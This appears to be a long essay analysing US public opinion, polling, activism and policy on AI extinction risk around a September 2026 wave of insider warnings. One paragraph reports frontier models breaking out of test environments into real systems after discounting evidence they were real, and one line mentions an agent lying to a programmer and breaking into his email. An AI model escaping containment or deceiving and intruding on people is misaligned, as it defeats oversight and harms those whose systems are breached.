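Pollsters asked about Fauci by name within weeks of his first briefings. The main polls on AI cover kinds of people rather than named individuals, so they don't measure how many Americans would recognise Hinton or Yudkowsky, or what those Americans think of them.

| Whom Americans trust on AI | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts, to govern AI | 56% | Fathom, 2025 |
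| Independent scientists, to make decisions about AI | 54% | Washington AI Network, May 2026 |
| Technology companies, to govern AI | 50% | Fathom, 2025 |
| State governments, to make decisions about AI | 41% | Washington AI Network, May 2026 |
| Congress, to make decisions about AI | 36% | Washington AI Network, May 2026 |
| Federal government, to govern AI | 35% | Fathom, 2025 |
| Leaders of AI companies, in general | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |

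Independent scientists are trusted most, but about 80% of Americans trusted each of Fauci and the CDC in March 2020. The gap in trust between technology companies and their leaders may come from the wording of the questions, the year between the polls, or people liking a company's product more than its leader. Fathom (2025) also promotes independent oversight of AI, so it had an interest in the result it reported.

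Many Americans aren't sure whose judgement to trust on regulating AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whether people would put more trust in their member of Congress or the chief executive of an AI company. The member of Congress got 34%, the chief executive got 26%, and 40% weren't sure. Heavy users of AI preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the figures for chief executives were unfavourable. Only 13% of the public trusted them a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

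Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, and international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists also did well. One in five people trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. During the pandemic, by contrast, people who liked scientists tended to worry more about the virus. Many of the people most worried about AI seem to have no expert they would listen to, which makes it hard to direct their worry towards any particular remedy.

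AI scientists as a group have a worse reputation than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of Americans to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their lowest score was 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences. That score offers some comfort to champions of AI risk, because people who rate AI researchers as careless may well agree with Hinton.

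Politics affects these ratings less than it affects ratings of other scientists. On the combined scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists when Walter and colleagues asked in 2023. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults also found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. An AI scientist who warns the public therefore starts with less goodwill than Fauci had, but faces less partisan hostility than a climate scientist does. This could change quickly, since Fauci lost Republicans' trust in only five months.

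None of these polls shows who would persuade people. Finding out would take an experiment in which different people deliver the same warning, and nobody seems to have published one on extinction risk from AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared different messages but did not vary who delivered them. Researchers could copy the design that Abu-Akel and colleagues used for Fauci and Tom Hanks, attributing the same paragraph to Hinton, a serving chief executive, an engineer who has resigned, a family doctor, a Republican senator or no one. They should also count how many readers contact a lawmaker, because Favero and colleagues found that people can trust a sender more without changing what they plan to do.

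### Warnings from insiders, and the charge of marketing

People tend to believe a speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interest. In an experiment published in 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, but not when he argued for giving them less. An AI engineer who says his industry could kill everyone has the same advantage. He also knows things that outsiders don't, such as how the latest systems behave in tests.

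The public is fairly willing to accept that such warnings are sincere. In a POLITICO poll in September 2026, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who issue warnings believe them, and only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Yet in a Quinnipiac poll the same month, roughly three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in those leaders. If both polls are about right, something like a quarter of the public thinks AI leaders are sincere and still doesn't trust them, which is quite reasonable when those leaders keep building a product they say might end the world.

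The charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing is strongest against chief executives. An executive who tells investors that a product could overpower humanity is also telling them that it is extremely powerful, and strict rules could hurt small competitors more than the company that asked for them. But such warnings are a strange way to sell a product to the public. Anthropic's burning-house advertisement annoyed many of the people it was supposed to reassure, and frightened voters may demand laws that cost the companies a lot.

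This objection is much weaker against people who leave. Jacob Coxon gave up his job as a researcher at Anthropic, a resignation that started the September 2026 coverage, and Hinton was at an age when he had little to gain from more attention. Critics have other objections to them. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and says that such people lack the "experience, wisdom, or credentials" to predict mass extinction. Bode also finds it suspicious that some insiders raised moral concerns only after years of high pay.

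Ball argues, more carefully, that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best, because the industry has spent years promoting the idea of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. On this view, an insider's sincere warning can still help the companies, because it repeats their claim that the technology is almost magically powerful. The linguist Emily Bender has similarly complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

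Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an expert on everything it might do to the world. An engineer can report that an AI agent lied to a programmer and broke into his email. Judging whether a more capable agent could defeat armies and governments partly requires knowledge of those institutions, which an engineer doesn't especially have. But nobody is an expert on human extinction, so the same objection would also rule out the people who say it won't happen. And if insiders know too little to be worth hearing, the fact that most people in the industry aren't worried is no reason for the public to relax.

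Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its approach to safety, has another concern about insiders. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, the public should consider what champions ask for as well as how frightened they sound, because someone who warns of extinction and then recommends voluntary standards is asking very little of the industry.

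### Persuading lawmakers one at a time

For about a decade, people worried about extinction from AI mostly tried to persuade elites. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants aimed at getting leading institutions to take the risk seriously, and some of the people they supported later worked in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. The turn to videos for a mass audience is recent.

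Alongside its videos, ControlAI still uses the older approach of appealing to politicians directly. Its staff write to British parliamentarians, often without an introduction, to ask for a meeting. They explain plainly that AI could cause human extinction and ask the politician to support a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By the group's own account, it briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 had supported the statement.

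Witte's model helps explain why this might work better than frightening the public. An ordinary person who comes to fear extinction has to hope somebody else will act. A member of parliament can ask a minister a question, propose an amendment or sign a statement that newspapers will report, so the remedy is partly within her control. Unlike a video, a meeting also lets her raise doubts and get an answer. Fauci and Birx's meeting with Trump in March 2020 was persuasion of this kind.

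The results of ControlAI's campaign are still hard to judge. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, and nobody compared them with a group that ControlAI did not contact. Signing a statement also takes very little commitment. Britain still has no law of the kind the signatories asked for, and such a law might have limited reach because the companies building the most powerful systems are mostly American.

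Lawmakers also want to know whether their voters care. Mass appeal could help show them that, but the effect may be small. If one in twenty of the 1.6 million views of ControlAI's paid video came from a different person in Britain, the video reached 80,000 people there, or about 120 in each parliamentary constituency. If one in a hundred of them then wrote to their MP, the average MP would receive about one email.

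## September 2026: warnings from AI insiders reach the mass public

Campaigners had spent years trying to reach a mass audience. In September 2026 an almost unknown researcher reached one overnight. Within a week, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI would destroy humanity.

### Break-outs, a resignation and a reply

Worrying news about AI had already emerged that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. Anthropic reported its first such case on 30 July and had disclosed four by 9 September. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet,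 and they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

A reader could take these near misses for ordinary software faults, but the warning that followed was harder to read that way. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X counts views, so probably fewer people saw them.

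Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

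The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as the resignation. He was still in charge of the work he was describing, so he was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than an employee who was leaving.

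The story spread quickly beyond the technology press. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries intensifying in the office and around the dinner table. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside. Like the advice in Shumer's essay, moving to the countryside is a private step; it might help someone in a riot but would not protect them from extinction.

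### Company leaders agree and the president does not

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. SmarterArticles adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct, and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's first commitment.

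President Trump took the opposite view. When he was asked on 11 September whether the possibility of extinction concerned him, he answered, "No, I don't have any", and said his concern was what would happen if America didn't win in AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that wouldn't happen, and he later called the fear of extinction a hoax. The quotations come from SmarterArticles, and other news organisations confirm his position, though not every word.

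Americans heard the heads of rival companies describe their own products as dangerous, while the president said they weren't. During COVID-19, party supporters often took their view of the danger from their leaders. This time they also heard warnings from businessmen, including Musk, who had supported Trump's 2024 campaign.

### Was the coverage out of proportion?

Some critics thought the episode was absurd. Bode called it a panic, and Ball blamed journalists for deferring to insiders. SmarterArticles reported that Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a big distraction from real issues.

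Bode and Ball object that the warnings lacked new evidence. Coxon's posts contained no new experiment, and Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate that nobody could check. The basic warning was more than three years old, since hundreds of experts had signed a statement about extinction in 2023. Bode and Ball have a point, because much of the coverage was about who was speaking rather than what anyone had discovered. But the summer's break-outs were new, and it is news when the person responsible for a company's alignment research says the company has no plan for the problem.

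Wachter complains that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in their experiments, and Americans still seem to have human misuse in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll published at the end of the month, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing it on their own.

Critics and campaigners can't tell from the number of articles alone whether there was too much coverage, because that also depends on how likely extinction is. A few weeks of headlines was very little if Hubinger is roughly right, but far too much if the chance is one in a million.

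### What the pollsters asked

POLITICO's poll came first. The research company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll found that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, a share that news reports rounded up to about two-thirds. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or non-existent.

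Several other polls followed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a poll for *The Economist*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table lists these polls alongside one from the year before.

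| Poll | When | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| POLITICO | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | – | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
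| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | – | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | – | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The figures of 53%, 63% and 73% in the last column are answers to different questions, so they don't show that fear rose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might well call that a moderate risk but wouldn't say that extinction was likely, and someone who puts it at 2% could still be somewhat concerned. SmarterArticles treats the figures as something like a trend when it says that the September warnings moved the numbers.

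Landymore's headline, that most Americans are "terrified" of AI, goes further than the POLITICO poll supports. The poll measured perceived risk, not emotion, and the largest group of worried respondents chose "moderate". Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, but the poll question set no time limit, so someone who expects trouble by 2030 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in three centuries.

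### Did the warnings raise concern?

Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question in March and September 2026, so its polls can show whether opinion changed. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from 55% in March. The larger change came earlier, with an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

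Answers to other repeated poll questions also grew more negative before September, especially about work. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) asked about the next ten years and found a smaller rise over a year, from 73% to 79%. Coxon was addressing people who had already been turning against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

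The public was also already alarmed about the pace of AI development. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's figure in late September was lower, at 64%, but the two organisations recruit their samples differently, so the difference doesn't show that the warnings reassured people. The polls suggest that this criticism of AI, the most popular one, was at least as common four months before Coxon resigned as it was in late September.

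None of this shows that the warnings failed, because Quinnipiac's repeated question was about daily life, and someone could come to fear extinction while still finding a chatbot useful for recipes. YouGov described concern as rising quickly after its September poll. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Fear of extinction most likely rose somewhat in September, but the national polls can't show by how much.

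A better test would have been to ask the same people the extinction question in August and again in late September, as Konechni's panel was asked about masks before and after Trump's interview. Researchers could then have compared people who had heard of Coxon with people who hadn't, though the two groups would probably have differed in other ways.

### The trend since 2023

People have cited Seismic Foundation data as evidence both of steady concern about AI and of a fall from 67% to 36%. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI might wipe out humanity, and the responses help resolve this conflict.

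In April 2023, shortly after the first famous open letter, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). By 20 November, the figure was 43% among 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% among 1,110 adults in a survey with the same wording, conducted from 27 November to 3 December 2024.

Concern about extinction fell by about ten points, not thirty, after the excitement of 2023. The 36% in the steeper version matches the 2024 result, but no result in this series is close to 67%. That starting figure probably comes from a different question, perhaps one about AI risks in general.

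Fear of extinction went down and then came back, but the claim of steady concern can also be right if it refers to caution, a milder feeling. In the 2024 survey, 53% of people felt cautious about advances in AI, and 54% did when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

Concern came back mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Unless moderates have become much less worried than either group, the national figure is now probably near half, above its 2023 level. The published figures compare years, so they can't show how much of the rise followed Coxon's resignation.

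### How the parties came apart

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI than liberals. As late as October 2025, a study by Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern. Together, all the personal characteristics it examined explained only 8% of the differences in concern.

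By the summer of 2026, the parties were moving apart on other questions about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Confidence among the whole public hardly changed, so the national figure alone would not have shown this reversal.

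The late September polls found the widest gaps:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast (YouGov, May 2026) | 77% | 68% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (POLITICO, 13–15 September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| Risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 29% |
| AI is moving too fast (AP-NORC, 24–28 September) | About three-quarters | About half |

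The two rows about speed suggest that Republicans became less worried between May and September while Democrats' level of worry stayed the same. Trump dismissed the danger between those polls, and based on the COVID-19 evidence, we would expect some of his followers to agree with him. But the polls used different samples and possibly different wording. The 24-point gap also includes only people who thought the risks "very serious", and many more Republicans may have thought them somewhat serious.

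The swap in confidence had happened by August, so the president's remarks in September can't have caused it. His administration had been promoting the AI industry since early 2025, and AI executives had appeared beside him at the White House. Democrats may have come to see AI as belonging to Trump and his wealthy allies. That would explain why fear of extinction rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

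Trust in Fauci fell mainly because Republicans turned against him. On AI, opinion has shifted mostly among liberals, which leaves far fewer people to win back. The POLITICO poll was under way on the day Trump complained of "negative forces", and 60% of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk. The 17% of Americans who thought destruction almost certain were evenly split between Trump and Harris voters.

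Voters also haven't decided which party to trust on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which would handle it better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. The AP-NORC poll let people choose neither, and about four in ten did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and they must include some people who voted for him.

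### Support for slowing down

Americans agree much more on the need for limits on AI than on how serious the danger is. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Nine in ten thought it was important for the country to have guardrails on AI. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

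Support for a complete halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When POLITICO offered a choice between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing because of its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. Evidently, some people who choose a pause over continuing would prefer something in between. CBS's result suggests the same.

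Campaigners for an international ban can fairly claim the support of a large minority of Americans, but not a majority. Amodei's proposal to slow down was closer to the middle of public opinion than Sanders's proposal to stop.

Support for limits also doesn't always come from fear of extinction. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. A senator who wants to please them could support a law on layoffs without addressing superintelligence.

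### How high AI ranks

SmarterArticles argues that the public's fear of AI is hollow. If most people really thought AI might destroy humanity, it says, they would have signed petitions, boycotted companies and based their votes on the issue, but "nothing happened". The objection is serious, but some of the article's evidence doesn't support it.

In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about 16 domestic problems, and healthcare came top. Gallup chose the problems and did not include AI, so these results don't support SmarterArticles' reading that people don't volunteer AI as a worry. The survey also came six months before the warnings. Comparing answers to Gallup's regular open question from before and after September would measure salience better.

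There is better evidence that extinction ranked low among people's worries about AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of voters named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. The poll was taken in February, so it too can't show the effect of Coxon's warning. But concern about extinction would have to rise a lot to match concern about electricity costs.

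SmarterArticles also treats continued use of chatbots as evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters, but this evidence is weak. One person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. In the October 2025 poll that SmarterArticles cites, 85% of chatbot users found them at least somewhat helpful. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their concerns, and Rutgers found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it.

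Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about his job, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Witte's model predicts this reaction when people hear a frightening message without a remedy they believe in. Coxon had told 100 million people in posts that companies were gambling with their lives, but they had no equivalent of "stay at home" to follow.

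Climate change shows that a fear like this can last for years without dominating politics. Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. Green parties did not come to power as a result. Respondents may not have meant "doomed" as a literal forecast, just as some of the 17% who called destruction by AI almost certain may have been expressing disgust with the industry. If that 17% did mean it literally, they represent about 45 million American adults. If one in a thousand of those adults had protested, 45,000 people would have turned out.

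### Marches and data centres

Actual crowds have been much smaller. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs its British branch, told reporters, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last."

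SmarterArticles presents this march as the most exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour. It shows how little support the movement had to build on, but it took place six months before the warnings, so it can't show that people failed to respond to them. There is little evidence from after the warnings. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with placards outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. Counts of calls and letters to Congress before and after 8 September would be better evidence than the march or the photograph.

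Many Americans have taken action against data centres by packing planning meetings, petitioning councils and suing developers. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted about $98 billion worth of projects that opponents had helped block or delay in three months of 2025, more than a year before Coxon was widely known outside the industry.

Their reasons are mostly local. Electricity costs were the top AI worry in February. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found 72% at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, but by only 13 points, the smallest gap among the industries surveyed. A family can join this fight because of its own electricity bill, and can win if one council votes no.

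Campaigners on extinction risk might welcome votes against data centres whatever the voters' motives, since powerful AI needs enormous amounts of computing. But a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, or abroad. Many of the protesters would also be satisfied if companies paid for their data centres' power and water, which would not reduce the risk of extinction.

### The midterm elections

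Data centres were prominent in several November midterm races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The Democrats won, and Reuters reported that investors worried about how this would affect data centre construction. The result doesn't necessarily mean that people were voting against AI.

The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were unhappy about the economy and Trump well before September. Neither party had a clear lead on AI. National results can't show whether fear of extinction changed votes. That would require evidence that people who feared it switched parties more often than similar people who didn't, or that candidates who talked about it did better than expected.

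Pollsters can also underestimate an issue until it affects people directly. In a conversation published by The Argument, an online magazine, its director of political data recalled that polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters. Abortion is an imperfect comparison, because women in some states lost a right almost immediately, while the September warnings took nothing away from anyone.

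### The Sanders–Casar bill and the lawsuit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the clearest connection with fear of extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI, pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal department for AI. SmarterArticles says they announced the bill on 3 September and formally unveiled it on 23 September. If so, they announced it five days before Coxon resigned, so he can't have inspired it. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, so the older approach of persuading politicians in person deserves more of the credit.

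Coxon gave Sanders a better argument. The day after the resignation, Sanders wrote that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Other politicians asked for less. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. By early December the Sanders–Casar bill had not become law, and Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

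On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. The complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, so those warnings did lead to action here. But a few lawyers can bring a lawsuit without widespread public fear, and the groups behind this one had been fighting large companies for decades.

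### The companies' own proposals

Since September, the companies have proposed more measures than Congress has passed. By 15 September, The Express Tribune had carried a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on that metric and offered to collaborate, but argued that the metric was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable.

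Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some people in these companies are afraid. The companies also have commercial reasons to want an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit that binds every competitor costs each company less than slowing down alone. Such a limit could also protect whichever companies are ahead. Outsiders can't easily separate these motives, and one person may have all of them.

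Public opinion might be another reason, but none of the September polls can have prompted Amodei's essay, because he published it four days after Coxon resigned and a day before POLITICO's pollsters began their interviews. He may still have been thinking about what the public would demand next.
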